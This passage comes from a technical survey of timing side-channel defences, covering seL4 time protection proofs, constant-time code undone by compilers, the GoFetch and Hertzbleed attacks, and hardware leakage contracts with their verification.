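Protection slowed the system modestly. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on either machine, compared with less than 2 without protection and at least 271 when every cache was flushed. Padding raised this to around 60 microseconds, or 0.6 percent of a 10-millisecond turn. Most of the benchmark programs ran less than 2 percent slower on Intel with half the cache, and less than 1 percent slower on Arm, where the largest slowdown was 6.5 percent. Some programs ran faster alongside an attacker with protection than without it, because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. The largest routine slowdown was on Arm, where passing a message between programs took 13 to 15 percent longer.

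### Proving isolation without a model of the cache

To rule out attacks that nobody had tested, Buckley and colleagues had to reason about timing on hardware whose details they didn't know.

Heiser and colleagues had argued in 2019 that this was possible, but Buckley and colleagues found the argument hard to formalize. The state of a cache depends on the exact sequence of reads and writes, which compilers and processors are free to rearrange. The earlier confidentiality proof used a deterministic specification to deal with the refinement paradox, but that wasn't an option here, because manufacturers deliberately leave cache behaviour unspecified.

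The proof leaves out the order of accesses and uses only the set of addresses the kernel might access, called the touched-address set. This set can be larger than necessary. For instance, if the kernel reads one field of an object, the set can include the whole object. The important condition, called the partition subset invariant, is that every address in the set must belong to the running domain's partition. The proof then covers every possible sequence of reads, writes and flushes that stays within the set.

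The method is therefore compatible with refinement. Suppose the abstract specification lists addresses 1, 2 and 3 as those a system call may touch, and all three belong to the current domain. The proof then covers C code that reads address 3 and then address 1, as well as machine code that reads them in the opposite order. But if the C code reads address 4, the refinement proof fails, and the researchers must add address 4 to the specification and prove the security theorem again.

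Information can still leak when a domain stays inside the set. Suppose domain B reads its own addresses 1 and 2 in an order that depends on a secret bit belonging to domain A. The order could leave a trace in the cache from which B can learn the bit. Buckley and colleagues therefore assume that the sequence of accesses depends only on hidden state that the running domain can already observe. This assumption relies on the hardware to keep the cache colours separate.

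In their model, the running domain can observe all the hidden state in the core, its own part of the outer caches, any part that shared kernel data can affect, and the exact time. The proof must show that none of these contains another domain's secrets. It deals with each place where a secret could end up:

| Location of the secret | Why the next domain can't observe it |
|---|---|
| Hidden state in the core | The kernel flushes it at the switch |
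| The old domain's part of the outer caches | The next domain uses other colours |
| Parts of the outer caches that shared kernel data affects | The kernel flushes them at the switch |
| The time at which the switch ends | The kernel pads it to a fixed value |

The model doesn't include a spy that measures times and acts on them. Buckley and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need one, because a spy can extract only information already in the state it can observe.

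Their main theorem states that confidentiality still holds when the model includes hidden processor state and time, provided the kernel meets three conditions. All of its operations must satisfy the partition subset invariant, and it must switch domains correctly. Finally, it must satisfy a version of the earlier confidentiality property that also requires the touched-address sets to match when two runs differ only in another domain's secrets. The researchers checked this theorem in Isabelle/HOL, but they had not proved that seL4 meets the conditions.

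The theorem also requires certain things of the hardware:

- There must be a way to reset all the hidden state in a core.
- The operating system must be able to divide the outer caches.
- It must be able to wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt.
- Every flush must have a known maximum duration.
- The time a flush takes may depend only on specified parts of the hidden state. For example, the time to flush an address from an outer cache may depend only on the cached data of the same colour.

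These requirements say much less about the hardware than a full model of a cache would, but they go beyond what the ISA provides.

Verifying padding requires only a simple model of time. In *seL4 Research Update*, Heiser (2022) represents the clock as a counter that only increases. The proof must show that the kernel stops waiting as soon as the counter reaches the starting time plus the worst-case duration of a switch. Ordinary proof methods can show this because it concerns what the code does. Someone still has to establish the worst case for the particular hardware. If a switch takes longer, the delay becomes visible.

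Work on the proof also revealed a flaw in the original design. Ge and colleagues had relied on reading the shared kernel data at every switch to put it in a known cache state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that ordinary reads and writes cannot guarantee this unless the cache's replacement rules are known. They modelled an instruction that would flush selected addresses from the outer caches, but later found that seL4 might not need it. If domains run in fixed turns, the kernel can give each one its own copy of nearly all the shared data. The exception is a link to the next domain in the schedule, which the kernel always reads in the same order.

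### A processor instruction for resetting a core

Wistoff and colleagues supplied the missing way to reset a core by adding an instruction, fence.t, to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor core. The instruction resets every register in the core that isn't part of the architectural state, and takes at least a specified time to finish. According to Buckley and colleagues, it increased the chip area by 0.4 percent and took no longer than flushing the innermost data cache, which time protection requires anyway.

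The fence.t instruction resets everything that the ISA doesn't mention, so it doesn't need a list of leaky components. In a mailing-list discussion, Gernot Heiser (2021) suggested that this could make the hardware side easier to verify. Engineers would have to show, from a detailed description of the circuit, that every register either belongs to the architectural state or returns to a fixed value when the core resets. PlanV, a Munich company, is working on a proof of the fence.t hardware, according to the Trustworthy Systems group's page on time protection. Without such a proof, a fault in the instruction could undermine the kernel's guarantee, much as faulty microcode undermined Intel's prediction barrier.

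Buckley and colleagues moved time protection to a CVA6 processor and repeated a version of the kernel experiment. The sender either made a particular system call or did nothing, and the receiver timed the same call. The channel carried 9.6 millibits with a shared kernel and 0.1 millibits with separate kernels, against a limit of 0.1 expected from chance. Buckley and colleagues created the kernel copies when the machine started, which made the code easier to verify than if they had copied the kernel later.

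### The state of the proof in 2026

Proving that seL4's own code satisfies the partition subset invariant, as the conditional theorem requires, remains a large task. Memory protection doesn't guarantee this, because the kernel can access any address in the machine. A flaw in the kernel might let a malicious program make a system call that touches another domain's part of the cache.

Buckley and colleagues first tried to record each address as the kernel touched it. The record existed only in the proof, but adding to it still counted as a change of state. The existing seL4 proofs were over a million lines long, and many relied on memory reads leaving the state unchanged. Once every read added an address to the record, large parts of the proofs stopped working. By 2023 the team had begun repairing them but had made little progress on the refinement proofs.

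Liang's thesis describes a different approach, which the seL4 researchers adopted in 2025. They insert a check before each memory access in the formal model of the C code, instead of recording addresses. The check passes if the address lies in the current domain's partition, and the proof must show that no check fails. A check doesn't change the state, so the older proofs about read-only operations still hold. The drawback is that the researchers have to prove time protection directly for the C code. They can't prove it for the abstract specification and rely on refinement, because that specification doesn't determine how kernel objects are laid out in memory.

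Liang tried the method on a small part of the kernel that looks up and updates capabilities. Repairing the proof for the first procedure took about five person-weeks, and most of the work on a second took about one. The second was faster partly because Liang had learned the tools. One part of the second proof remained unfinished. Liang also assumed results about a complicated procedure that searches for capabilities, and a fixed map of which domain owns each address. Liang was cautiously optimistic that the method would work for the whole kernel.

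In July 2026, Sison reported that the central proof was still in progress. It must show that references to kernel objects never point outside the current domain's partition. The team had otherwise connected the abstract specification to the theory that Buckley and colleagues developed. According to the abstract of Sison's talk that September, *Where are we with time protection*, the new approach removed the main cause of damage to the existing proofs, but the verification was still ongoing.

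Even a finished proof for the C code would not immediately cover the machine code, because the compiler may reorder memory accesses or introduce new ones. The thesis leaves extending the proof to machine code for later.

### What remains outside the proof

The current proof effort covers only domains that never communicate. Many useful systems need one-way communication, in which domain A can send to domain B but B must not be able to signal back. Preventing B from signalling back is difficult because even reading a message affects the cache. If A and B share a page of memory, B can push parts of it out of the cache by reading, and A can detect this by timing its own accesses. Notifications have a similar problem because the kernel writes to B's memory when A notifies B, and how long the write takes can reveal something about B.

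The team has tried several solutions. Copying the message between separate areas of memory is slow, and reserving cache colours for shared memory wastes space. Reading the shared page to reset its cache state still leaks. The team is now building on a RISC-V cache that the operating system can divide into parts of different sizes and flush separately.

The proof also assumes a single core that runs one thread at a time. Verification of seL4 on several cores is a separate, unfinished project. With two cores, a sender can also signal through the shared connection to memory. Flushing doesn't help, because the connection stores nothing to clear. Time protection avoids this channel only if all cores run the same domain at once, which cloud companies would find too wasteful. Ge and colleagues accept this gap in the cloud because they know of no attack that uses the connection's bandwidth to spy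 on an uncooperative victim. They also point out that cloud customers can communicate over the internet, so nobody can prevent deliberate signalling there.

Buckley and colleagues also exclude power use, temperature, sound and electromagnetic emissions from the model, because measuring them generally requires being near the machine. Undocumented hardware is harder to exclude. In the 2021 mailing-list discussion, Gerwin Klein, who leads much of the seL4 verification work, wrote that the method needs enough documentation to show which instructions might change hidden state. Researchers can search a processor for undocumented features, but they can't know whether they have found them all.

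Finally, time protection doesn't change how long a program takes to do its own work. An encryption routine whose running time depends on its key still leaks information about the key to anyone who can time its replies, and preventing that is up to the people who write and compile the program.

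## Constant-time code and the compilers that undo it

Programmers write constant-time code to keep a program's running time from revealing secrets. The major cryptographic libraries contain a great deal of it, but they rely on ordinary compilers, which are free to put back the secret-dependent steps that programmers removed.

### Three rules and the model behind them

Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of software defences against Spectre, summarize constant-time programming in three rules:

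1. Branches must not depend on secrets.
2. Memory addresses must not depend on secrets.
3. Secrets must not be operands of instructions whose duration varies with their operands, such as division on many processors.

The name "constant-time" is slightly misleading, because a constant-time program may take longer to encrypt a longer message, provided the message's length isn't secret. The rules restrict things the ISA describes, rather than time itself, so a programmer can follow them without knowing how long anything takes.

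The model behind the rules assumes an attacker who sees every branch and every address. Let L(σ) be the leakage trace, the list of branch outcomes and memory addresses that a program produces when it starts in state σ. The program is constant-time if:

for all σ and σ′ with the same public data: L(σ) = L(σ′)

This is noninterference with the leakage trace treated as a public output, as *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) points out. Adding the operands of variable-time instructions to the trace would cover the third rule, but Cauligi and colleagues leave them out for simplicity.

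Equal traces guarantee equal running times only if the hardware's hidden state is affected only by what is in the trace. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary cache, whose contents depend on which addresses a program reads but not on the values stored there. If it holds for every component, two runs with the same initial hidden state and the same trace take the same time, whatever the size or design of the cache. Spectre gets around the constant-time rules because the trace leaves out transient execution.

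### Choosing without a branch

Suppose a program must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. An "if" statement would do this, but the branch would reveal the bit. The constant-time version first turns the bit into a mask, which is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. It then computes:

result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)

With x = 1100 and y = 1010 in binary, the calculation goes as follows:

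| Secret bit | Mask | x AND mask | y AND NOT mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1100 | 0000 | 1100 |
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 1010 | 1010 |

The program executes the same instructions in both cases. Masks also hide which table entry a program uses. The program reads every entry and masks out all but one, so a lookup in a 16-entry table takes 16 reads instead of one.

### How a compiler restores the branch

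The C specification covers a program's results but not its running time. The masked version and the version with an "if" always return the same result, so a compiler may replace either with the other, and it usually chooses the one it estimates to be faster.

Trail of Bits, a security company, describes how this happens in LLVM, the framework behind the C compiler Clang. According to Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support*, a proposal to LLVM's developers from August 2025, the compiler transforms the masked code in three steps on ordinary 64-bit PC processors:

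1. An early simplification step detects the mask pattern and replaces it with a "select", an instruction in the compiler's internal language that chooses between two values.
2. The part of the compiler that handles this processor family turns the select into a conditional move, which takes the same time whichever value it picks.
3. A later step may replace the conditional move with a jump.

Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, explain that the compiler makes this last change inside inner loops if it estimates that the processor will predict the jump well. Every step preserves the result, so the compiler still meets its specification. The programmer can't make it treat the bit differently, because neither Clang nor GCC has a way to mark data as secret.

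In one of Trail of Bits' examples, Clang 20.1 compiles a masked table lookup into code that jumps according to the secret index and reads the table only when it reaches the right entry. The compiled code breaks the first two rules, although the source follows both.

A compiler can also turn a full-scan password check back into an early-exit one. In *How Optimisations undermine Cryptographic Software*, Meusel (2026) showed that GCC 15.2 compiled a full-scan routine into a loop that stops at the first difference, because nothing after that point can change the result.

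### Leaks in five of eight libraries

*Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain et al., 2024) measured how often compilers undo constant-time code in real cryptographic libraries. The researchers compiled eight libraries with nine versions of GCC and 14 of LLVM, at up to seven optimization levels, for six processor architectures. They ran each program in an emulator several times with different secret keys and recorded every branch and memory address. Because they kept all random numbers fixed, any difference between the records had to come from the key.

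Some libraries also contain leaks in their source code, so the researchers filtered out the functions they knew to be affected. Of the 5,716 programs that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5 percent) had at least one key-dependent branch and 368 (6.4 percent) had at least one key-dependent memory access. The leaks were in five of the eight libraries: BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL\* and Libsodium. They were more common on less popular architectures, such as MIPS and RISC-V, and in newer compilers.

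HACL\* is the most striking case, because its developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. One of its functions uses a mask to choose between two numbers. For RISC-V and 32-bit PC processors, three successive versions of LLVM replaced the mask with four branches at every optimization level except the lowest. The verification remains valid for the source code, but it doesn't cover the code an ordinary compiler produces from it.

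Schneider and colleagues sorted the causes into three groups:

| Programmer's code | What the compiler did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selects a value with a mask | Replaced the mask with a branch or a choice of address | HACL\*, BearSSL |
| Always performs an operation that sometimes has no effect | Added a branch that skips the operation | Botan |
| Tests a compound condition once | Split it into several branches | BoringSSL |

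In BearSSL, the compiled code for 64-bit PC processors contained a conditional move and no branch, but still leaked. The compiler used the move to choose between two addresses and then read only the chosen one, so the secret determined which block of memory entered the cache. In Botan, the compiler added a branch to skip a single XOR, one of the fastest processor operations. Schneider and colleagues consider this a misguided optimization, because the branch takes longer than the XOR it skips.

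The percentages don't measure how many deployed programs are vulnerable, since the study gave rare combinations of compiler and processor the same weight as common ones. Schneider and colleagues also didn't try to recover keys, and some of the leaks may be useless to an attacker. But their method can also miss leaks, because it compares only a few runs of each program and doesn't check the third rule.

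Programmers can't avoid the problem just by copying code that compilers haven't broken so far. When Schneider and colleagues made harmless-looking changes to a safe routine, such as moving the mask calculation into its own function, compilers introduced leaks. Turning off optimization reduced the number of leaks but didn't eliminate them.

### What compilers and libraries changed

Geimer and Maurice compiled the same programs with older and newer versions of GCC and LLVM and traced each new leak to the optimizations that caused it. A few optimizations caused most of the leaks. Programmers can turn these off with compiler options, some of them undocumented, without changing any code. In their tests, this removed every leak that a compiler had added to constant-time source code and slowed programs only slightly. Their tool also compares sample runs, so it might have missed some leaks.

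Trail of Bits considers it generally impractical to switch off important optimizations, because the code around constant-time operations usually benefits from them. It proposed a new Clang operation, `__builtin_ct_select`, that chooses between two values and must never be compiled into a branch. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) reports that first tests at ETH Zürich found no leaks at any tested optimization level and little slowdown for most cryptographic operations. Developers of several libraries, including BearSSL and the Rust Crypto project, wanted to use the new operation instead of hand-written assembly.

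Some LLVM developers objected that protecting a single operation isn't enough, because the compiler might still produce code that leaks the same secret elsewhere. They preferred a new type for secret values that would permit only safe operations. Supporters of the narrower approach replied that secret types would take far more work and would need a safe selection operation anyway. Friedman (2025), reviewing the code in *Add \_\_builtin\_ct\_select for constant-time selection* that November, was still sceptical of the narrower approach.

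Adoption has been slow. An automated report on LLVM's *Add \_\_builtin\_ct\_select for constant-time selection* (2026) shows the proposed code still failing one of its own tests in May 2026. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1.0 don't list the operation among the additions, and the unfinished notes for version 24 don't mention it.

The 2024 study found no compiler-induced leaks in Mbed TLS, a library for small devices. But Mbed TLS's *Compiler-induced constant-time violations* (2026), a security advisory from March, states that recent versions of Clang can introduce such leaks on some platforms in code that checks the padding of decrypted messages. The advisory lists all versions of the library as affected but rates the severity as low. A user's exposure depends on how the library was compiled. Debian's *CVE 2025 66442* lists the flaw as unfixed but unimportant, because Debian doesn't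 build Mbed TLS with Clang.

### Compilers proved to preserve constant time

A compiler can instead come with a proof that it never adds such leaks. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compiled programs behave as their source code specifies, but the original proof covered only the programs' results. In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) modified CompCert slightly to remove possible sources of leakage and added leakage traces to its model of each internal language. They then proved that the modified compiler turns constant-time source code into constant-time machine code.

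Jasmin is a programming language for cryptography, close to assembly, with its own verified compiler. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Leakage*, proved a similar result for it by relating the leakage of the source program to the leakage of the compiled one. If p is the source program and c the compiled one, the idea is to find a function F, which may depend on the program but not on its data, such that:

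Lc(σ) = F(Lp(σ)) for every starting state σ

If two starting states give the same source trace, applying F gives the same compiled trace, so the compiled program is constant-time whenever the source is. The source trace of the masked selection contains no branch and is the same for both values of the secret bit. If the compiler adds a branch, the compiled trace is "jump" for one value and "no jump" for the other. No function F can map one source trace to two compiled traces, so the proof fails for this optimization.

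The guarantee covers only the leaks in the model, and programmers give up some speed and convenience to get it. In a 2009 comparison by CompCert's creator, Xavier Leroy, CompCert's code for PowerPC processors ran 7 percent slower than GCC's at the first level of optimization and 12 percent slower at the second. Programmers who choose Jasmin must rewrite their code in a new language, and then again for each kind of processor. Schneider and colleagues write that verified compilers are rarely used in practice because they support fewer processors and produce slower code.

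A constant-time-preserving compiler doesn't repair source code that already leaks. *FreeSBee* (2026) adds a step to CompCert that tracks where secret data flows and rewrites the affected code to remove timing differences. It tests this on AES, a standard cipher, using both measurements and an analysis of the compiled program. It covers mainly branches and only partly caches.

### Checking the compiled program

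Developers who keep an ordinary compiler can check the code it produces. Schneider and colleagues used tools that compare runs with different secrets, as did Geimer and Maurice. *DALC-CT* (2026) also analyses traces of low-level code. Such tools work with any compiler and can identify the leaking instruction, but they can't prove that there are no leaks, because the program might take another path on an untested input.

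Formal analysis of the machine code can prove that it is constant-time, and no later compilation step can undo that proof. But the analysis takes a lot of effort and expertise for each kind of processor, so developers usually reserve it for the most popular ones. A library that relied on it would have to distribute compiled programs instead of source code, or ensure that everyone who compiled the source got exactly the same program.

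Libsodium's developers test it on more than 20 platforms, and it had only two flagged leaks in the 2024 study. Schneider and colleagues think the testing helped but warn that the comparison may be unfair because Libsodium was also the smallest library.

### Processor modes for data-independent timing

Even a perfect compiler depends on the processor to make each instruction take the same time for all data. Arm and Intel promise this for a published list of instructions when the processor is in a particular mode, called Data Independent Timing (DIT) on Arm and Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT) on Intel. RISC-V instead has an extension called Zkt, a list of instructions whose timing must never depend on their data on any chip whose maker claims to support the extension. These promises are a limited form of leakage contract.

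Only some processors have the modes, and software has to turn them on. On Intel processors, a program has to rely on the operating system to do this, which is one reason Trail of Bits left the modes out of its proposal. Tatham (2025) pointed out in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, a review of part of the new code, that the compiler's guarantee may therefore depend on DIT being on while the program runs. Version 1.24 of the programming language Go, released in February 2025, added a function that turns DIT on for a chosen piece of code. How much the modes slow a program depends on which optimizations they disable, and Intel has warned that its mode may slow future processors significantly more than current ones.

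### GoFetch: a prefetcher that reads data as addresses

The constant-time model assumes that the values in memory don't affect the cache. Apple's M-series processors violate this assumption because they have a data memory-dependent prefetcher, which examines the data that a program loads. If a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher fetches whatever is at that address, in case the program is about to use it. This speeds up programs that store lists of addresses.

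Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *GoFetch*. Suppose a program uses a secret bit and a mask to choose between an ordinary number and an attacker-supplied number that looks like an address, and later reads the result back from memory. The program takes the same branches and accesses the same addresses for both values of the bit, so it is constant-time. But if the bit selects the attacker's number, the prefetcher brings an extra block into the cache, which the attacker can detect with a cache-timing attack.

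To attack real programs, the researchers chose inputs that would produce an address-like value in the middle of a calculation only if a guess about part of the key was correct. Their attack ran on an M1 without special privileges, on the same group of cores as the victim, and recovered keys from four constant-time implementations. Collecting the data took under an hour for a 2,048-bit RSA key and for Kyber-512, a little over two hours for a 2,048-bit Diffie-Hellman key, and about ten hours for Dilithium-2. Kyber and Dilithium are designed to resist quantum computers. The M2 and M3 have similar prefetchers.

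Manufacturers can't easily fix the prefetcher in existing chips, but software can sometimes avoid it. The researchers found that turning on DIT disables the prefetcher on the M3, though not on the M1 or M2. On those chips, a program can run its cryptography on the slower efficiency cores, which don't have the prefetcher. Apple responded by directing developers to its guidance on DIT. OpenSSL's developers replied that attacks from the same machine are outside their threat model, and Go's cryptography team considered the problem low severity. A recent Intel design also has a prefetcher of this type, but its stricter conditions for treating a value as an address prevented the attack.

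### Hertzbleed: when the clock speed depends on the data

A program that takes the same number of cycles for every secret can still take different amounts of time. Processors slow their clocks when they reach a power or heat limit, and the power a calculation uses depends partly on the data, because flipping more bits takes more energy. If a processor runs at 3 GHz with one secret and 2.95 GHz with another, a calculation of 3 billion cycles takes 1 second with the first and about 1.017 seconds with the second.

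In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) found that the clock speed of Intel and AMD processors depended on the data being processed. They used this effect to steal keys over a network from servers that used SIKE, an experimental encryption scheme. They sent messages chosen so that, for certain patterns of key bits, most of the server's calculation operated on zeros. This used less power, so the processor ran faster and the server replied sooner. The attack recovered a full 378-bit key from Cloudflare's implementation in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89, although both were constant-time.

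Intel and AMD published advice for software developers and planned no microcode updates. Disabling the processor's boost mode usually prevents the leak but makes the processor much slower. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their code to reject the harmful messages, which slowed decryption by 5 and 11 percent respectively. Weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE with a mathematical attack that used no side channel.

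The original attack depended on an unusual property of SIKE, so it was unclear how many other programs were at risk. *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets* (Wang et al., 2023) extended it to constant-time implementations of ECDSA, a common signature scheme, and Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme. The paper also showed that a web page could use the effect to read pixels from another site in Chrome, because the graphics processor's power use changed the main processor's speed.

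DIT and DOIT don't prevent Hertzbleed, because they control how many cycles an instruction takes, not how long each cycle lasts. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), a study of proposed digital-signature schemes, lists frequency scaling among the leaks that the usual constant-time rules don't cover. It concludes that whether programmers should defend against such leaks depends on the hardware and on how much security they need.

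## Specifications that state what the hardware may leak

Constant-time code is safe only if a processor's timing depends on nothing except branches, memory addresses and the operands of variable-time instructions. Programmers have mostly had to assume this. A leakage contract makes it part of the processor's specification by adding to the instruction set architecture (ISA) a statement of what each instruction may reveal. In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) proposed using such contracts to divide the work between programmers, who keep secrets out of everything the contract lists, and hardware designers, who ensure that nothing else leaks.

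### Atoms, traces and attackers

Reineke builds a contract out of atoms, each of which describes one possible leak. An atom is a pair (π, φ), where the condition π selects the instructions the atom applies to and the function φ gives the information they may leak. For example, π might select every division, and φ might give the value of the divisor.

A contract LC is a set of atoms. For an architectural state σ, it lists the information from each atom that applies to the next instruction:

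LC(σ) = {φ(σ) : (π, φ) is in the contract and π(σ) holds}

Let ISA*(σ) be the sequence of states that the ISA prescribes for a run starting in σ. Applying LC to each state in turn gives the contract trace, LC(ISA*(σ)). A programmer can work out this trace without knowing whether the processor has a cache.

A processor's full state consists of the architectural state σ and the hidden microarchitectural state μ. IMPL*(σ, μ) is the sequence of full states the processor goes through starting from σ and μ, one per clock cycle. The attacker model is also a function, ATK, which takes each full state and returns what the attacker can observe in that cycle, such as the addresses in the cache or only whether an instruction has just completed. The sequence of observations is the attacker trace.

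A processor satisfies a contract for a given attacker if:

for all σ, σ′ and μ: if LC(ISA*(σ)) = LC(ISA*(σ′)), then ATK(IMPL*(σ, μ)) = ATK(IMPL*(σ′, μ))

In other words, if two runs have the same contract trace, the attacker can't tell them apart. Both runs start with the same hidden state, because otherwise the attacker might see differences that the runs themselves didn't cause. The formula resembles speculative noninterference, but it is a requirement on the processor and covers every program.

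### A processor with a division shortcut

Reineke's toy processor, which divides by 0 or 1 faster than by other numbers, has only two instructions. One loads a constant into a register. The other divides one register by another and gives −1 if the divisor is 0. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes one cycle. Executing it takes one more, or 32 more for a division by a number other than 0 or 1. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, therefore count 2 cycles for a division by 0 or 1 and 33 for any other.

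The processor meets its ISA, which sets no limit on the number of cycles. To find out which contracts it satisfies, take an attacker who sees when each instruction completes, and these four atoms:

- A1: for a load, the constant
- A2: for a division, the dividend
- A3: for a division, the divisor
- A3′: for a division, whether the divisor is 0 or 1

The table compares pairs of runs that perform one division with the same dividend but different divisors:

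| Divisors | Cycles | Trace under {A1, A2} | Trace under {A3} | Trace under {A3′} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 42 | 2 and 33 | same | different | different |
| 7 and 8 | 33 and 33 | same | different | same |
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 2 | same | different | same |

The processor violates the contract {A1, A2} because the runs in the top row have the same contract trace but take different times. It satisfies {A3}, since the divisor is the only data that affects timing. But {A3} lists more than the processor leaks, because it distinguishes 7 from 8, which an attacker with a clock could not tell apart. The processor also satisfies {A3′}, which matches the leak exactly.

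A program P keeps its secrets under a contract if:

for all σ and σ′ that contain P and differ only in secrets: LC(ISA*(σ)) = LC(ISA*(σ′))

Suppose register R1 holds a secret, and a program loads 7 into R2 and then divides R1 by R2. Under {A3}, the load adds nothing to the trace and the division adds 7, whatever the secret is, so the program is safe. A program that divides by the secret is unsafe, because the secret appears in the trace.

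A more exact contract makes more programs acceptable. If every possible value of the secret is at least 2, dividing by it is safe under {A3′}, because the trace always records that the divisor is neither 0 nor 1. Under {A3}, the programmer would have to avoid that division for no benefit.

### From the program to the hardware

The main theorem about contracts combines the two definitions. If a program P keeps its secrets under a contract, and a processor satisfies that contract for an attacker, then P keeps its secrets from that attacker on that processor:

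for all σ and σ′ that contain P and differ only in secrets, and all μ: ATK(IMPL*(σ, μ)) = ATK(IMPL*(σ′, μ))

The proof takes two steps. P does not leak its secrets under the contract, so two runs of P that differ only in secrets have the same contract trace. The processor satisfies the contract, so two runs with the same contract trace also have the same attacker trace.

Programmers and hardware designers can therefore do their proofs separately. A program proved safe under a contract is safe on every processor that satisfies it, including processors that don't exist yet. Guarnieri and colleagues also show that a processor that satisfies one contract satisfies all weaker ones, meaning those that permit more leakage. Old code stays safe on new hardware unless the manufacturer weakens the contract, in which case programmers can see what has changed.

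Proving that the hardware satisfies the contract is harder, because the property involves four traces, two from the ISA and two from the processor. The property also depends on the processor's functional correctness. If a faulty processor jumped to the wrong instruction, the contract trace would no longer describe the code the processor ran.

Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*, separate the two concerns. Let LC(IMPL*(σ, μ)) be the contract trace calculated from the processor's own registers and memory whenever it completes an instruction. Their decoupling theorem states that if a processor correctly implements its ISA, it satisfies the contract exactly when:

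for all σ, σ′ and μ: if LC(IMPL*(σ, μ)) = LC(IMPL*(σ′, μ)), then ATK(IMPL*(σ, μ)) = ATK(IMPL*(σ′, μ))

This works because a correct processor goes through the same architectural states as the ISA, so the two ways of calculating the contract trace agree. A tool can then check for leaks by comparing two runs of the processor, without a separate model of the ISA. For a simple two-stage processor, this cut the checking time from 33 hours to less than two. Someone still has to prove that the processor is functionally correct, but methods for that already exist.

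### Contracts for processors that guess

An ISA has no transient instructions, so a contract that follows only the ISA's own steps has no natural way to describe Spectre. Guarnieri and colleagues therefore also define contracts that follow each mispredicted branch for a limited number of steps. Their model of a processor speculates only at branches. Three of their contracts are:

| Contract | Leaks on the correct path | Leaks on mispredicted paths | Modelled hardware that satisfies it |
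|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential constant-time | Branches and addresses | None | Simple processor without speculation |
| Speculative constant-time | Branches and addresses | Branches and addresses | Ordinary speculating processor |
| Sequential architectural | Branches, addresses and all loaded values | None | Speculating processor that restricts the use of transiently loaded data |

The sequential architectural contract is useful even though it lets the hardware leak every value that a program loads on the correct path, because it protects data that the program loads only transiently. In Spectre variant 1, a bounds check stops the program from loading the secret byte on the correct path, so the byte never appears in the contract trace and the hardware must not leak it. A browser that confines untrusted code with bounds checks needs no further protection against this attack on a processor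 that satisfies the contract.

But an encryption program has to load its key, which then appears in the trace. No such program can be safe under this contract, even if its branches and memory addresses don't depend on secrets. Guarnieri and colleagues conclude that the hardware defences they studied support sandboxing but not constant-time programming. Cryptographic code still needs speculation barriers or additional checks, even on processors with these defences.

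### Proofs for small processors

The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues also introduced LeaVe, the first tool to prove that a processor's detailed circuit design satisfies a leakage contract. LeaVe models two copies of the processor with the same contract trace and tries to prove that their instructions complete in the same cycles. It starts with candidate facts about the pair, for example, that a particular register always holds the same value in both copies. It discards any fact that a clock cycle could make false, then tries to complete the proof with the rest.

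In a pipelined processor, an attacker may see an instruction's effect on timing before the instruction completes and its entry appears in the contract trace, so LeaVe looks a limited number of cycles ahead. It produced proofs for three open-source RISC-V designs, DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex, taking less than 25 hours for the most complex ones.

*RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) extends such checks to processors that execute instructions out of order. Its method adds circuitry to extract the ISA-level trace during the analysis. Designers can remove this circuitry before manufacture. The paper covers one in-order processor, three out-of-order processors and five versions with added defences. It still describes scale as a challenge, and Reineke considers the out-of-order designs that such tools can handle relatively simple.

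In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) prove functional correctness and the absence of leaks together. They know of no project that has combined separate proofs of the two into a single theorem. They explain that combining them would be difficult because the leading methods for proving correctness allow a looser match between processor and ISA than the decoupling theorem needs.

They also had to deal with the refinement paradox. An ISA may let the hardware choose the instruction after which it responds to an interrupt, and a processor could base that choice on a secret. In Granite, any choice that affects what an attacker can see must come from a function that receives only public information. If a program's contract trace doesn't depend on its secrets, the proof must show that some function f exists such that:

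attacker's observations after m cycles = f(m, public data), for all m and all secrets

Designers may choose any f, so they can decide how long each instruction takes, but they can't make the duration depend on a secret because f doesn't take secrets as input.

Lau and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to verify a pipelined processor with branch prediction, interrupts, and input and output. They combined this with a proof that a compiled program for the cipher Salsa20 follows the constant-time rules, producing a single theorem about the program running on the circuit. The contract connects the two proofs but doesn't appear in that theorem, so readers don't have to trust that the contract is correct. The processor implements only a small selection of RISC-V instructions and runs one thread, from instruction memory that programs can't change.

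### Deriving contracts automatically

Someone has to write a contract before anyone can prove that a processor satisfies it, and few people know a processor well enough to list all its leaks. In *Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors*, Mohr, Guarnieri and Reineke (2024) built contracts automatically from a template of 762 atoms, each describing a possible leak. They simulated pairs of short programs and recorded which pairs took different times. An optimization program then selected atoms that accounted for every difference while flagging as few as possible of the pairs that took the same time. They applied the method to Ibex and to CVA6, a larger core that can run Linux. But a contract derived from tests can miss leaks that the tests didn't trigger.

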